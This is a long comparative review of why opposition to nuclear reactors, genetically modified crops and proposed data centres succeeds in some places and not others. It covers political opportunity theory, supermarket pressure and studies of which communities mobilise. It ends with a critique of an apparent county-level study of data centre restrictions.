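| Strength of the movement | 0.34 (not significant) | 0.37 (not significant) |
| Dependence on imported energy | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.27 (not significant) |

The four countries missing from the right-hand column are Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opponents organised before the government had committed itself to nuclear power. All four dropped their plans, although none scored above 4 on the index. Kolb's explanation is that a government can abandon a plan cheaply but not a half-built industry. Once a state has spent heavily on reactors, it will usually persist with them, and opponents then need courts, regional governments or referendums to obstruct it. Institutions mattered in such states, but Kolb argues that earlier writers overstated their role by missing how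 much depended on timing, public opinion and divisions among politicians.

The charge is fair, but the figures do not show that conflict among politicians was the cause. The four countries that stopped early were also small, with hostile publics and divided parties, so the correlations cannot separate these influences. Kolb graded political conflict from histories covering 1973 to 1986, the same years in which the programmes succeeded or failed. A party that turned against nuclear power after the plans had stalled would therefore raise its country's score without having caused the stall. Kolb also gave Sweden the highest grade for political conflict, yet it lost only about 8% of its reactors.

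Part of the disagreement over institutions is about how to classify countries. Kitschelt treats Sweden as open and West Germany as closed. On Kolb's index, West Germany is among the most open countries, and Sweden, with 2 points, is barely more open than France. Kitschelt included how parties and ministries absorb new demands, while Kolb counted mostly constitutional features. Both definitions of openness are reasonable, but they can place the same country at opposite ends of the scale, so researchers need to choose one before using the theory to make predictions.

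### How protest could stop a reactor

Kolb proposed three mechanisms by which demonstrations lead to cancelled power stations, because a correlation does not show how this happens, and traced them through particular countries. In the first, which he calls disruption, protest causes a crisis serious enough to force concessions. The other two work through the courts and through politicians' fear of losing votes.

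Disruptive protests against nuclear power succeeded in West Germany but not in France. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, for most of the year, until the state government and the contractor agreed to a moratorium. Late in 1976, 10,000 people demonstrated at Brokdorf and fought with police, which put nuclear power at the top of the national agenda. State branches of both parties in the federal government then began to adopt anti-nuclear positions. In July 1977 between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on the French reactor site at Creys-Malville. That protest also became violent, but the French government did not change its policy, and the movement lost much of its credibility.

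Kolb attributes the difference between France and West Germany to their political parties. The French Socialists were divided over nuclear power and argued mainly about who should own and profit from it. West Germany's proportional voting system let the new Green Party affect election results with as little as 2% of the vote, while similar support did not have that effect in France.

Opponents of nuclear power also had more success in court in West Germany than in France. A 1976 amendment to West Germany's atomic law allowed a licence only if the operator had taken every precaution that science and technology made necessary, and judges had to decide what that meant. In 1977 courts suspended construction at four sites, including Brokdorf, where the judges noted that politicians disagreed about whether the public interest required the reactor. France had no atomic energy law, only regulations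 and decrees, so opponents could challenge little except procedure. They sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981, and courts generally dismissed the cases or ruled against them.

German opponents seldom won outright in court. Kitschelt found no case in either West Germany or the United States in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a nuclear licence. Kolb identifies only one later victory, at Mülheim-Kärlich, where two decades of lawsuits closed a reactor after a short period of operation. Lawsuits mainly delayed reactors. Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes a de facto moratorium that West German courts imposed until the industry had somewhere to put its waste. The authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. Delay made reactors more expensive, and by the time a case ended,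 the country often needed less electricity than planners had forecast.

Political decentralisation may slow construction even without lawsuits. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) proposes that the capacity and autonomy of regional and local governments partly explain why Western reactors have taken longer and longer to build, while East Asian ones are still built comparatively quickly.

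The third mechanism is public opinion, which can change policy without a crisis or a court. In 1973 a Danish utility announced plans for the country's first large reactor, and the governing Social Democrats supported nuclear power. In August 1976 the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from polls how strong the opposition was and declared that nuclear power would need broad public support. The government removed it from the energy programme. The polls came before the decision, which is good evidence that opinion influenced policy, although a European survey in 1978 still found Danes almost evenly divided.

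The Irish evidence is weaker. Ireland's energy minister postponed the planned reactor at Carnsore Point in May 1980, the same month that the main opposition party dropped its commitment to nuclear power. Kolb estimates that opponents outnumbered supporters by 10 points that year, but the estimate is a straight-line interpolation between a 1978 survey, when supporters were ahead, and a 1982 survey, when opponents were. The Irish may therefore have turned against nuclear power after the postponement, as Koopmans and Duyvendak would expect.

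### How far the theory can be trusted

Rucht (1990), in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, compared the United States, France and West Germany and found the idea of a political opportunity structure, as then formulated, too simple to explain the variety of the movements' groups, strategies and tactics. Changes over time support this criticism. In 1975 French protesters helped Germans occupy the site at Wyhl, but by the end of the 1980s German activists dominated the few remaining protests at French power stations near the border. France's constitution had hardly changed, so it cannot explain the French movement's collapse. The Socialists' turnaround in 1981 can explain it, but only if the theory covers parties' changing positions as well as fixed institutions.

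Austria shows how much could depend on chance. In 1978 the governing Social Democrats called a referendum, which they expected to win, on opening a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. Most leaders of the conservative opposition argued publicly for a No vote. Opponents won by 50.47% to 49.53%, a margin too narrow for any theory of institutions to have predicted, and the plant never opened.

Adding more factors makes the theory more realistic but harder to disprove, since any result can then fit some combination of them. Kolb wrote in *Protest and Opportunities* that two decades of research had established with certainty only that "some political opportunities matter sometimes". There is firmer agreement that neither a critical public nor large protests are enough to turn policy against nuclear power, as *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* concludes from a comparison of Western European countries.

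Kolb notes that some scholars, including the sociologist James Jasper, have questioned whether movements caused the cuts at all. There is some reason for doubt in the United States, where utilities ordered 231 reactors up to 1974, only 15 afterwards and none after 1977, so orders had stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and reactors had become much more expensive. Koopmans and Duyvendak accept that in the United Kingdom the industry's own problems did more to shrink the programme than the very weak anti-nuclear movement did.

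Kolb replies that protest contributed to nuclear power's poor economics. He cites a 1981 estimate that German nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7 without the delays caused by court orders and new safety requirements. The estimate appeared in a nuclear industry magazine, which had an interest in blaming the courts, and some of the safety requirements would probably have come anyway. The broader argument is still plausible, because opponents delayed reactors long enough for forecasts of demand to fall, which weakened the case for building them. If demand had grown as planners expected in 1974, many of the delayed German reactors might well have gone ahead.

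Estimates of how much nuclear capacity was cut depend on which forecast a researcher uses as the baseline. Kolb recalculated the gap between planned and actual capacity using three successive forecasts. West Germany had lost nothing by the 1974 forecast, 32% by the 1977 one and 9% by the 1982 one. Forecasts often rose after the oil crisis and fell again once opposition had begun to take effect, so they reflect the effects of protest to different degrees. Counts of disrupted data centre projects also depend on the choice of baseline.

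### What became of the phase-outs

Germany's anti-nuclear movement eventually reached its goal through the Greens, the party it had helped to create. The Greens entered the federal government in 1998 as the SPD's partners, and in 2002 the coalition wrote a gradual phase-out into law. Kolb attributes that decision partly to the Greens' place in government. A government led by Christian Democrats extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but changed course after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. It shut eight reactors and required the rest to close by the end of 2022. During the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government let the last three run a few months longer. They closed in April 2023, more than 36 years after the SPD had called for a phase-out within ten years.

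Germany's chancellor, the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz, has called the nuclear exit a mistake. But his party's 2025 coalition agreement with the SPD contains no plan to reopen the reactors, which their owners are dismantling.

Sweden had promised much earlier to close its reactors, but it later withdrew the promise. After a referendum in 1980, parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. In 2010 the government instead reversed the policy and allowed new reactors to be considered, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Shaping the nuclear future* recounts. Only two of Sweden's twelve reactors had closed by then, both at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. Their owners closed four more between 2015 and 2020 because they were no longer profitable. In 2023 the government set a target of at least 2,500 MW of new nuclear capacity by 2035, and in 2025 parliament approved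 state loans and price guarantees to help finance it. The Netherlands, whose government had defused protest in 1986 by putting off its decision, is also planning new reactors, with a larger role for the state than in Sweden.

The timing of the closures probably helps explain why the German policy lasted and the Swedish one did not. Germany shut eight reactors at once in 2011, so a later government would have had to rebuild or repair them to reverse the policy. Sweden set its deadline thirty years away, and eight general elections took place before the government dropped the policy.

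## Why did Europe resist genetically modified crops when America did not?

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops succeeded across most of Europe, while opponents of nuclear power had succeeded only in some countries. Breeders make GM crops by changing a plant's DNA directly, for example by adding a gene that lets it survive a weedkiller or produce its own insecticide. American farmers adopted them so quickly that by late 1999 about 60% of the food in American grocery shops came at least partly from GM crops. Around the same time, British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products and the European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM crops.

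A GM crop has to sell as food, so its opponents could put pressure on shops as well as on the state. A power company, by contrast, can order a reactor without asking its customers.

### How the rules diverged

American officials decided in the 1980s that GM crops needed no law of their own. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* (Vogel, 2001) describes how a White House working group divided regulation among three existing agencies. In May 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would treat GM foods like any others, and in 1994 it cleared the first, a tomato called Flavr Savr. Firms had to label a GM food only if the food itself raised a safety problem. In 1997 the Department of Agriculture simplified its procedure for 80 to 90% of GM plants.

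The EU did pass a new law, Directive 90/220, in 1990. A firm had to submit a risk assessment to one national authority, and any other member state could then object to the product's sale. Even after approval, a government could provisionally ban a product that it had reason to think was risky.

The directive caused little public dispute until late 1996, when the first American soya harvest to include GM beans reached Europe. GM beans made up only about 2% of the crop, but exporters had not kept them separate, and Monsanto, the American firm that developed them, did not label them. Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes. That December the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a Swiss firm's GM maize despite objections from several governments, and in April 1997 the European Parliament called on the Commission to suspend the approval.

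The EU introduced labelling rules in 1997 and 1998. On 24 June 1999 its environment ministers expressed support for a halt to approvals. The EU never made the halt law, but by then it had in practice stopped approving new genetically modified crops, and it did not resume until 2004.

The American share of Europe's maize imports fell from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999, largely because the EU had approved only four of the eleven varieties that American farmers could grow. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found against the EU on all the main issues in 2006, as Stephan (2012) recounts in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*. By then the EU had replaced its halt on approvals with stricter rules that required firms to label GM food, trace it through the supply chain and monitor crops after release.

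### What Europeans objected to

Europeans opposed GM food but not biotechnology in general. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell 2000) reports a 1999 survey that asked 16,082 people in the 15 EU member states whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. People welcomed genetic tests for inherited disease and medicines made with modified bacteria, but they were neutral about GM crops and opposed to GM food.

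Gaskell grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. Opponents considered an application useless, risky and immoral, and did not want it encouraged. Supporters gave the opposite answers, and "risk-tolerant supporters" saw a risk but accepted it. Among people who fitted one of these patterns, the share opposed to GM food rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999, which looks like a large shift against it.

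The 53% excludes more than half the sample, though, because many people skipped a question or gave mixed answers. Among everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters of both kinds fell from 32% to 21%. A supermarket or minister who had counted on public support would still have noticed that fall.

Americans were less worried even before the conflict began. In a 1995 survey cited by Vogel, 21% of Americans considered genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 85% of Swedes, 60% of Austrians, 57% of Germans, 39% of Britons and 38% of the French.

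### Protectionism and mad cow disease

European farmers had little to gain from the EU's restrictions on GM crops, although American critics often accused the EU of protecting them. The EU grew only 6 to 12% of the soya it used, so the rules mainly made animal feed more expensive. France, the member state most sensitive to farmers' interests, at first supported GM maize. European biotechnology firms also lost sales and lobbied for lighter rules.

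A food scandal is a better explanation. Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), is a fatal brain disease of cattle. The British government insisted for years that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that ten people had probably caught a human form of the disease from cattle. GM soya arrived months later. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of Britons strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29% to 40%. Finucane (2002), in *Mad cows, mad corn and mad communities*, adds that Europe then had no central food regulator to reassure the public. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* points out that governments in several countries, including France and Germany, had also let HIV-contaminated blood reach patients.

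The scandal helps explain why British opinion hardened when it did, but not why Europeans were warier than Americans to begin with. The 1995 survey came before the announcement, and the most worried countries in it were Sweden and Austria, where BSE was not yet a domestic problem. Contaminated blood also reached American patients. Stephan suggests that dislike of a technology can lead people to distrust whoever approves it, rather than the other way round. Eurobarometer surveys, the EU's regular opinion polls, are consistent with this. Trust in those managing the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999 but recovered sharply by 2002, while European rules kept getting stricter.

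The United States also had scares over GM crops. In 1999 a laboratory study reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. In 2000 StarLink, a GM maize approved only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells. Public attention to both soon faded, so a regulatory failure does not always cause a lasting conflict.

### Rules on products and rules on processes

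American regulators did not care how a breeder had made a GM tomato if it was as safe as an ordinary one. The EU regulated genetic modification itself, so altering a plant's DNA was enough to bring it under a special law.

This difference determined what opponents could see and contest. In the EU, they could fight the approval that each new crop needed, and the law treated GM food as a separate category that could be labeled. American shoppers had no such label, and in August 1999 only 33% of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food. In *The Politics of Genetically Engineered Foods*, Bereano and Kraus argue that Americans were quiet because they did not know this, not because they were content. Both were critics of the industry, but polls partly support them. In a *Time* magazine poll in January 1999, 81% of Americans wanted mandatory labels.

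Few Americans felt strongly about labelling GM food. When surveys by a food-industry body asked an open question about what they would like to see on labels, only 1 to 2% mentioned GM ingredients, though almost everyone will agree to more information when a pollster offers it.

Process rules alone did not create the conflict. The EU's directive was six years old when the soya arrived, and the Commission had begun approving GM products under it. Labels did not necessarily drive shoppers away either. The British firm Zeneca introduced a clearly labelled GM tomato purée in 1996, and it sold well.

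### Supermarkets as a pressure point

Similar campaigns against GM food had different results in Britain and America. Schurman and Munro, in *Targeting capital* (2009), found that the British movement effectively closed the national market to GM food in the late 1990s, while the American one had a negligible impact. They attribute this partly to the economic structure of the food industry. Schurman, in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), criticises research on social movements for concentrating on openings in the state (the political opportunity structure) and neglecting openings in the industries that movements attack.

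A few large supermarket chains sold much of Europe's food under their own names. They competed for the same customers and had invested nothing in GM seed. If one chain went GM-free, its rivals risked looking careless. The first to do so in Britain was Iceland, a frozen food retailer whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace. Sainsbury's and others followed, and Gaskell judges that they acted more to protect their competitive position than out of concern for safety. People in his focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that the food had been unsafe all along, so the shops' response to public fear increased it.

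European firms could also keep GM and ordinary crops apart cheaply because many small companies handled seed and grain, Stephan notes, drawing on the political scientist Thomas Bernauer. American food retailers were more dispersed, and most large American food companies opposed labelling. However, pressure also worked in American markets that a few buyers dominated. McDonald's, Frito-Lay and McCain, the world's largest maker of French fries, announced around 2000 that they would not buy GM ingredients, and Monsanto stopped selling its GM potato in 2001.

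Animal feed is hard to reconcile with the industry explanation. Europe continued to import very large amounts of GM feed, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, and about 80% of its American soya went to animals. EU law does not require a label on meat or milk from animals that ate GM feed, so shoppers could not tell these products from others, and their boycott was limited to labelled foods.

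Opponents could also influence companies without winning a vote or a court case. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German pharmaceutical firms, found that protest weakened the managers who championed biotechnology, divided executives and made investment look riskier. Some firms moved money away from biotechnology projects in Germany.

Opponents of GM crops could use market pressure, which opponents of nuclear reactors had largely been unable to do because households could not choose where their electricity came from. Data centres are more like reactors in this respect, since chatbot users cannot tell which data centre is handling their requests. But a small number of technology companies own or rent many of the largest sites and care about their reputations, so campaigners may still be able to press them directly.

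### What the shopper got out of it

Gaskell found that people supported a technology only if they saw a use for it, and tolerated the risk if they saw a large benefit, as with medicines. The main GM crops of the 1990s saved farmers work or pesticide and earned money for seed companies, but shoppers' food was no better than before. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (2004), by Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, therefore disputes the common view that opponents had merely misjudged the danger and that experts could correct them by explaining the science better.

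A visible benefit did not guarantee that a product would stay on sale, though. Zeneca's GM tomato purée was cheaper than its rivals, but Nettleton (1999), a supporter of GM food, complained that Sainsbury's dropped it along with its other GM products. Most Americans accepted GM food without seeing any benefit, because they did not know they were eating it. The lack of a benefit seems to have mattered most once people knew they had a choice.

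### Habits of judging experts

Another explanation is that countries differ in how the public decides which claims to believe. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, calls these accepted ways of testing claims "civic epistemologies". In the United States, rival parties attack each other's evidence in court or before an agency, and a claim that survives counts as sound. In Britain, people have tended to trust experienced public servants and expert committees. Germans have put more weight on bodies in which all the interested groups reach a joint view.

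This helps explain why BSE did so much harm in Britain, where the government had asked the public to rely on such experts. The explanation is harder to test on other countries, because Jasanoff developed the types largely from the biotechnology disputes they are supposed to explain.

Stephan traces the difference to older attitudes toward food and farming. Many Europeans see farmland as part of nature and local food as part of their identity, while Americans keep those feelings for national parks and expect farms to produce cheap food. Vermont, which has small farms and landscapes like Europe's, went further than most states in regulating GM crops. Vogel replies that Europeans eat plenty of fast food and that British cooking is not especially natural. He also points out that American regulators used to be more cautious than European ones. A 1958 law banned any food additive that caused cancer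 in animals, and in 1989 a campaign led the United States to become the only country to ban Alar, a chemical used on apples, although there was little evidence of danger. Deep-rooted national cultures cannot easily explain why Europe and America switched places within twenty years.

### Many vetoes, and something to veto

Vogel argues that Europe resisted because its regulation in general became more cautious from the mid-1980s. Green parties and consumer groups gained influence beyond the northern countries, a series of scandals discredited officials, and new EU treaties gave more power to the European Parliament, where those groups had allies. In 1993 precaution became a guiding principle of the EU's environmental policy. A strict rule in one country could also spread, because any national ban put the question before the other 14 governments.

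In 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg halted new approvals of genetically modified crops by declaring that they would block them until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. A proposal needed 62 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, where governments vote. These five had 30, so nothing could pass without at least one of them. The Commission could legally have approved crops anyway, as it had in December 1996, but it did not try again after the uproar over that approval. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* reports that five governments still opposed the rules meant to end the halt.

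The United States also has many places to block a decision, as its high score on Kolb's index reflects, so the number of such places would not have predicted its quiet acceptance of GM food. Opponents could seldom use them because most crops needed little approval under the product rules, which left no decision to overturn. States could do little either. When Vermont's law on labelling GM food took effect in 2016, Congress overrode it within a month with a weaker national law.

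### Differences inside Europe

Some of these explanations can't account for differences between European countries, which all had the same directive and the same access to Brussels. The table shows opponents as a percentage of people who fitted one of Gaskell's three patterns in 1999.

| Country | Opponents of GM food | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 81% | An intense national campaign led to supermarket boycotts |
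| Austria | 70% | The government opposed EU approval of a GM rapeseed |
| France | 65% | The government first backed GM maize, then turned against it |
| United Kingdom | 53% | Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients |
| Finland | 31% | There was little public debate |
| Spain | 30% | Farmers began growing GM maize in 1998 |
| Netherlands | 25% | Biotechnology firms and farm exporters had a strong position |

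BSE does not explain the differences between European countries well, because Britain was the centre of the scandal but ranked only in the middle for opposition to GM crops. Food culture does not explain them well either. Stephan admits that nobody has convincingly explained why Spain and Portugal, which have strong culinary traditions, had so little debate. Gaskell suggests that people in modernising economies such as Spain, Portugal and Finland connected biotechnology with progress. By that reasoning Greece should also have been supportive, but it became one of the most critical countries between 1996 and 1999. Gaskell thinks the campaign there may be the reason.

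Spain also had a practical reason to grow the EU's one widely planted GM crop, a maize that resists an insect that bores into the plant and is a serious pest in parts of the country. Most maize is fed to animals. In 2018 the GM variety covered 35% of Spain's maize fields and 6% of Portugal's, according to *Investigating the status of transgenic crops in Iran*. Finnish farmers grow hardly any maize, so the lack of GM fields there is not evidence of public resistance.

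France is the best comparison with Spain, because it has the same pest and its main farmers' union wanted the seed. Much of the difference was political. The Greens joined the French government in 1997, and their environment minister, Dominique Voynet, refused to give final consent to two products that France had already backed. José Bové's small farmers' union supplied protesters, and the public was far more hostile than in Spain. France had nearly the same constitution during the nuclear conflict, when it was the textbook case of a closed state, but opponents of GM crops had a party in government on their side, supermarkets willing to listen and a second place to press their case, in Brussels. The comparison therefore supports allies and hostile opinion as explanations more than fixed national institutions, although we cannot tell from two countries how much each contributed.

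### How long the EU's rules lasted

The strict rules outlasted the panic of the 1990s. The EU's main GM law dates from 2001 and is still in force. Governments did not lift their national bans after the EU lost the WTO case, and the Commission failed to make them do so. In 2015 the EU gave each country the right to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety. Public opinion softened slowly. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* cites surveys in which the share of Europeans reluctant about GM food fell from 86% in 1999 to 60% in 2019. Continued imports of GM feed probably helped the rules last, since they spared livestock farmers costs that might have led them to campaign for repeal.

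The law did not create the single market the Commission wanted, in which approved crops could be sold everywhere, but in most countries opponents succeeded in keeping GM crops out of fields and shops.

The first major retreat concerned gene editing, a newer technology that can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from an unrelated species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the GM law. The European Commission proposed lighter rules in 2023, and governments adopted them on 21 April 2026. *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026), from the Commission's IP Helpdesk, reported that some members of the European Parliament were expected to challenge the deal, which had involved years of argument over patents, but Parliament approved it without amendment on 17 June.

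The new regulation divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have changes that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, and authorities will treat them much like ordinary crops. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the test is now the plant's final genetic make-up instead of how it was made, which moves the EU towards the American approach for these plants. Category 2 covers the other edited plants, which will still need authorisation. Governments may ban their cultivation, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, and organic farmers cannot use plants from either category.

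The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules also cover gene-edited plants. Crops with genes from unrelated species, including the soya that started the dispute, stay under the 2001 law.

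## What makes a community resist a proposed facility?

National politics strongly influenced what happened to nuclear reactors and GM crops, but data centre disputes usually start with a proposal for a particular site. Some towns fight these proposals, others accept them and a few welcome them. Researchers were slow to explain why towns respond differently because they mostly studied the ones that fought.

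### Counting the towns that stay quiet

Studying only communities that protested can make a feature they share look like the cause. A researcher might find an active residents' association in each of ten towns that protested against a power station. If ninety other towns had both a power station and an association but did not protest, the association explains very little, and the researcher would miss this without studying those towns. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain. The sociologist Doug McAdam argues in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* that it also makes protest seem much more common than it is.

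McAdam and Hilary Boudet therefore studied communities that had a reason to protest, whether or not anybody did. Between 2006 and 2011 they compared 20 American communities where companies had proposed large energy projects, such as terminals for liquefied natural gas. They chose the projects from formal reviews that federal regulators required for significant environmental risks, so the selection did not depend on who had complained.

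In *Explaining Variation in the Level of Opposition to Energy Projects*, McAdam and Boudet (2012) found one opposition movement across 20 communities, and it did not last long. The communities held 28 protests, 24 of them in the community with that movement, and none involved arrests, injuries or property damage. In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as a welcome source of jobs. McAdam and Boudet remark that a newcomer who knew the United States only from research on social movements might imagine its communities "awash in protest activity".

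The count depends on what qualifies as a movement. In *To Act or Not to Act*, Boudet and Rachel Wright evidently used a looser definition and found movements in 10 of what appear to be the same 20 communities. The other half did little or nothing.

The sample in McAdam and Boudet's *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012) probably understates resistance somewhat. It includes only projects that survived until their environmental review, so it would miss any community that drove a developer away in the first few months. The proposals also date from 2000 to 2005, before most residents could organise through social media.

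### Threat, experience and money

Wright and Boudet looked for what the ten mobilized communities had in common. They read local newspapers, gathered census data and interviewed people on all sides, then used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. In this method, researchers score each community from 0 to 1 on how fully it meets a condition, such as having experience of earlier disputes, and look for combinations of conditions that usually accompany protest. This can reveal conditions that matter only in combination. But 20 cases are too few to test many conditions at once, since five conditions that are each either present or absent already make 32 combinations.

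Communities were more likely to mobilize against a proposed project if they had no industry of that type, or if they had opposed something similar before. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *What Makes People Mobilize*, Wright and Boudet think such communities were quicker to see a project as a threat. Political opportunity and resources were also present, but they did not by themselves explain why a movement emerged. They better explained why some anti-nuclear campaigns got further than others, so they may matter more once a campaign has begun.

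The finding about existing industry may not carry over to data centres. A town with a power station probably has many people who earn a living from it and so have a reason to support a second one. A data centre employs only about 50 people, and neighbours who have heard its cooling equipment for years could easily turn against the next proposal.

Even an obvious injustice does not always make people act. In an experiment published in 1982, the sociologist William Gamson and two colleagues recruited 33 groups through a newspaper advertisement. They told participants that their discussion would set the community standards for judging a petrol station owner whose station an oil company was trying to take. The organiser increasingly pressed them to make statements supporting the company, until it was plain that the firm was using them to influence a trial. Slightly fewer than half the groups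 resisted. McAdam concludes that people need a shared account of the injustice and some sense of belonging together. Strangers lack that sense of belonging, which is why movements tend to grow out of existing groups, as the Montgomery bus boycott grew out of black churches.

People who expect to profit from a project have less reason to fight it. Fedor Dokshin studied towns in New York State that were deciding between 2010 and 2013 whether to allow fracking, which extracts gas by cracking underground rock. As Miklian summarises the results, residents were more likely to win a local ban if they worried about drilling nearby and few landowners in town stood to earn money from gas leases. A data centre developer typically deals with a small number of landowners, so most neighbours receive nothing directly. They may benefit from the tax revenue, unless the council has waived it to attract the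 firm.

Wind farms offer another comparison. Their opponents, like those of data centres, complain about spoiled views and noise, but data centres also use large amounts of power and water, as the Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, notes. Research on wind farms had the same selection problem as research on protest. *Opposition “overblown”?* (Giordono, Boudet and colleagues, 2018) criticises earlier work for relying on a few controversial cases and instead compares 53 proposals in the western United States. Leah Stokes and colleagues studied wind projects across the United States and Canada from 2000 to 2016 and found significant opposition to about one in six. Opposition was more likely against larger projects, in areas with more white residents in the United States, and in richer communities in Canada. The findings on race and wealth fit the theory that protest needs resources.

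Some communities may be quiet because governments chose sites where they expected little resistance. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich found that governments in Japan, France and the United States tended to put nuclear power stations, dams and airports where civil society was weak, meaning that residents had few or shrinking associations through which to organise. If opponents organised anyway and kept going, agencies were more likely to turn from coercion to persuasion and subsidies.

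If data centre developers look for places where they expect little resistance, the lack of protest at a site is partly a result of how they chose it, and is a poor guide to how another town would react. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. Developers also need cheap land and a large grid connection, which limits how far they can choose sites on this basis.

### Starting from a list of every county

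Miklian avoids part of the selection problem by starting with all 3,222 American counties and their equivalents rather than with known disputes. He compiled a list of 2,191 data centre projects from four public sources, including air-pollution permits, and matched them to the 603 local restrictions adopted between January 2017 and October 2026.

Of the 703 counties with a recorded project, 189 (27%) had adopted a restriction, compared with 256 (10%) of the 2,519 counties without a recorded project. Of the 445 counties that adopted a restriction, only 147 certainly had a project on record when they first did so. Another 9 got their first project later, and in 33 the order is unclear.

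A council can easily restrict something that nobody has proposed, and it can copy the wording from another town. Some of these councils may have been reacting to a project missing from the sources, because developers negotiate privately and Miklian could record only what became public. Either way, a researcher who began with disputed sites would have overlooked many of these 256 counties.

### When councils act

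Miklian also found that counties were more likely to adopt their first restriction after a project became public. In an average month, about one in every 1,000 counties adopted a first restriction. After an announcement, the monthly rate in that county was 0.89 percentage points higher than in other counties at the same time. Most of the increase came in the month of the announcement and the five months after it, when the rate was 1.76 points higher. It was 0.38 points higher in the next six months, which is too small and uncertain to distinguish from no increase, and 0.49 points higher after that.

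An extra 1.76 percentage points a month adds up to roughly one additional county in ten adopting a restriction over six months. The raw counts are similar. Of the 274 counties with a dated announcement, 33 adopted their first restriction in that period, nine in the following six months, and 12 in the year after that. An announcement therefore makes a restriction much more likely, but most counties do not adopt one in the first six months.

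In Miklian's explanation, an announcement draws public attention just as officials face their first decisions about the project. But developers choose when to announce, and people sometimes learn about a project earlier. Nine counties adopted a restriction before the announcement, five of them in the two months before, so people had probably already heard about the projects.

Miklian's analysis of timing covers every county that adopted a restriction, whether or not the restriction stopped anything. It shows when councils tend to act, but it doesn't establish that acting early works, or that successful resisters were most likely to act in the first six months, as Miklian writes in the abstract.

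### Whether restrictions spread

One council's moratorium can give another a model to copy and some evidence that voters will approve. Miklian expected this to happen most between neighbouring counties where the same opposition group was active. In the three months after a county adopted a restriction, neighbours that shared a group with it adopted their first restriction in 5 of 54 monthly observations. Counties that shared a group but not a border did so in 14 of 202. Both are far above the sample's usual rate of one in 900.

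But restrictions were multiplying nearly everywhere in 2026, so some counties would have followed their neighbours by coincidence. Miklian allowed for this by comparing counties in the same state and month. The estimated increase for neighbours with a shared group was 5.76 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.22 to 12.73. Because the interval includes zero, the data are consistent with no effect. For counties without a shared border, the estimate was 1.41 points, and the interval again included zero.

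Miklian describes a strong spillover between neighbouring counties in the abstract but calls the test for it inconclusive in the body of the paper. The body's more cautious wording is right. The evidence that groups were active where the records put them is also poor. When language models checked a sample of 100 records against excerpts from their sources, they found full support for the named group in seven and partial support in ten.

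It is hard to tell whether opposition spreads from one community to another or arises independently, as two cases in Iowa show. In July 2026 a local radio station reported that Linn County had paused new data centre applications. Seven weeks later the city council of Waterloo, in another county served by the station, also adopted a pause. Waterloo residents may have got the idea from the news, but they had also learned that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar, which would have been reason enough to want a pause.

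### Whether restrictions stop construction

Early restrictions look very effective at first sight. Miklian examined 898 projects with known announcement months and checked whether construction had begun by October 2026. He counted a restriction as early if a local government in the county adopted it in the announcement month or the next five. Construction had begun on 16% of the 110 projects in counties with an early restriction and on 47% of the rest.

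Most of the gap reflects when the projects were announced. Of the 110 projects, 86 were announced in 2026 and had at most ten months to get started. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size, the gap fell to 7.89 points. He then split the 110 projects by whether his sources recorded any opposition, such as a protest, in the county before its first restriction.

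| Projects | Number | Construction started | Difference from projects without an early restriction, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | – |
| Early restriction, all | 110 | 18 (16%) | 7.89 points lower (95% interval: 16.75 lower to 1.99 higher) |
| Early restriction, opposition recorded first | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.35 points lower |
| Early restriction, no opposition recorded first | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.16 points lower |

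The overall gap could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The same was true when Miklian counted restrictions adopted within three, nine or twelve months. His estimates therefore do not establish the claim in his introduction that restrictions in the first six months are the most effective at halting construction.

The last two rows differ by 18.81 points (interval 6.67 to 31.12), which is too large a difference to dismiss as chance. Miklian had predicted a difference in the opposite direction, with restrictions working best where residents had organised first.

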